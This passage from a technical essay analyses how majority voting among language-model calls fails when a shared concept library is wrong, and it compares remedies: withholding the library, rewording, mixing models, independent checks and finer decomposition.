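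Checking a library carefully once may therefore be a better use of effort than adding a second library or more votes. If reviewers removed nine out of ten wrong concepts, the error rate with eleven votes would fall from 1.0% to 0.1%. Going from three votes to eleven without a review cuts it only from 1.1% to 1.0%. One review also benefits every question that uses the concept, while extra votes have to be run again for each question.

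### Withholding the library

Some of the calls could work without the library, relying on what the model learned in training. A wrong concept in the library would not affect them, but they would probably make more other mistakes. If a call without the library errs 10% of the time, replacing one of three voters with such a call raises the overall error rate in the model above from 1.1% to 1.3%, because the weaker voter does more harm on the 99% of questions with a sound concept than good on the rest.

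Calls without the library are more useful for testing the concept. On yes-or-no questions, a call that reads the concept and a call without it would disagree about 12% of the time if the concept is sound and about 82% of the time if it is wrong. A developer could ask both kinds of call ten questions that depend on the concept and investigate the concept if they disagree on five or more. Under the model's assumptions, this rule would have less than a 0.4% chance of missing a wrong concept and less than a 0.4% chance of flagging a sound one.

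This is the same procedure as running two versions of a program against each other before putting them into service, as in the Project on Diverse Software. The comparison with software is an inference, and it would fail if the model had written the library, because a call without the library could repeat an error contained in it, and the two would agree.

### Rewording the question and changing the model

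Meyerson and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the prompt or adding noise to it so that a peculiarity of one wording does not affect every vote, but they did not test this. Other evidence is mixed. Rewording did little for the financial questions that Bahuguna described or for votes among generated programs, but in Checkers Jumping, GPT-5.2 went from getting one step right half the time to always getting it right when it started a few moves earlier.

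Rewording the question, like altering the inputs in Ammann and Knight's work, helps against a narrow failure region, such as a step that is hard only from a particular starting point. It does little against a wrong concept in the library, because the same concept accompanies every rewording. A paraphrase that left the concept out would amount to withholding the library.

Using different models has more support. Pushkin and Abbé compared where several models went wrong in the 13-checker puzzle and found that the models mostly struggled with different steps. They suggest that combining models could help, but they did not run a mixed vote. Mixed votes did better among Nogueira and colleagues' generated programs. Different models can still share a mistake, as *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* found for the circle fault.

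These results concern mistakes that come from the models. If every model reads the same wrong definition, using a different model helps only if it is more likely to notice and ignore the error. The models' agreement on ordinary test questions doesn't measure how likely that is, because those tests did not include a false definition.

### Checking by another method

A check that does not depend on the library can remove errors that no vote would catch. Aksu gives a formula for its value. If the check accepts a right answer with probability β and a wrong one with probability α, passing it multiplies an answer's odds of being right (the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong) by β/α. A check that accepts 98% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by 49, which cuts the error rate for three votes in the model above from 1.1% to 0.02%.

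The formula requires that the check's mistakes be unrelated to the reason the answer was wrong. If the checker is another call that reads the same library, a wrong concept will mislead it too. If it then accepts 90.2% of the wrong answers that follow from the concept, the error rate among accepted answers falls only to 0.9%. Checking can even make results worse. In Krishnamaneni's example with nine votes, shared failures in 10% of cases and a checker that is always wrong during a shared failure, checking every answer raises the error rate from 11.57% to 11.80%.

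Ordinary programs can make some of these checks without a language model. Meyerson and colleagues' system rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Pushkin and Abbé's voting runs had no such filter. On the hard steps, o4-mini's most common error was to drop one checker from a long row of the same colour, and a program that counted the checkers would have rejected those answers. If 60% of the answers on a step were wrong and all of them had a checker missing, discarding them would leave only correct answers to vote on. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that red-flagging can deal with systematic errors in general. Counting would also not detect two swapped checkers.

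The check must also test the right property. If someone used the strategy for an even number of disks on a 21-disk Tower of Hanoi, every move would be legal and every position would contain all the disks. Only a check of the finished tower against the goal would reveal the error. In factored cognition such a check is often hard to find, because a developer who could easily verify the final answer would not need to split the question.

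A vote can also show where the reasoning needs checking. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* proposes examining the evidence at points where the calls' reasoning diverges instead of counting their answers. This can recover a correct minority answer, but it gives an auditor no divergence to examine when all the calls rely on the same wrong concept and follow the same reasoning to the same conclusion.

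### Smaller steps and the one-half threshold

Advocates of extreme decomposition have a reasonable reply to the objection that voting fails when most calls are wrong. They can make each step so small that most calls get it right. A call that makes 70 decisions and gets each one right 99% of the time gets all 70 right only about half the time, so voting among such calls helps little. If a separate call makes each decision, every call is right 99% of the time, and voting works very well.

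Meyerson and colleagues informally require that, at each step, a right answer be likely and no wrong answer be more likely. They calculate that the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of decisions per call, because long answers rarely match exactly. If each decision is 99% accurate, two calls that each make 100 decisions would both be completely right only about 13% of the time. Their experiment supports the argument, but on a puzzle whose steps are all alike and whose solution the prompt supplies.

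In a smaller experiment, the same group used calls to split the problem as well as solve the pieces. The task was to multiply two five- or six-digit numbers, which is hard for language models without tools. Some calls proposed ways to split each multiplication, others voted on the proposals, and the system solved the parts in the same way. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones. However, there is a well-known way to split multiplication into parts, which may not be true of a disputed medical or legal question.

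The smallest possible step can still be too hard. In Checkers Jumping, each call had to make only one move, yet some error rates exceeded one half. Splitting the task also removed helpful information, since the models did better on the hardest steps when they worked through several moves at once. A better notation might lower the error rates. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers, as the Tower of Hanoi prompt numbers the disks, but they did not test this.

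Splitting a question into smaller steps does not make a wrong concept less likely to mislead, because the concept is still an input to each step. In the model above, splitting might reduce the 2% of ordinary errors to 0.1%, but it would not change the 1% chance that the concept is wrong or the 90% chance that a wrong concept misleads each call. A developer can also decompose the task of checking the concept, using separate calls to ask whether its definition is correct, what follows from it and whether known cases contradict it. Those calls need evidence from outside the library, and if the model answering them has the same misconception, more than half of them may again give the wrong answer.
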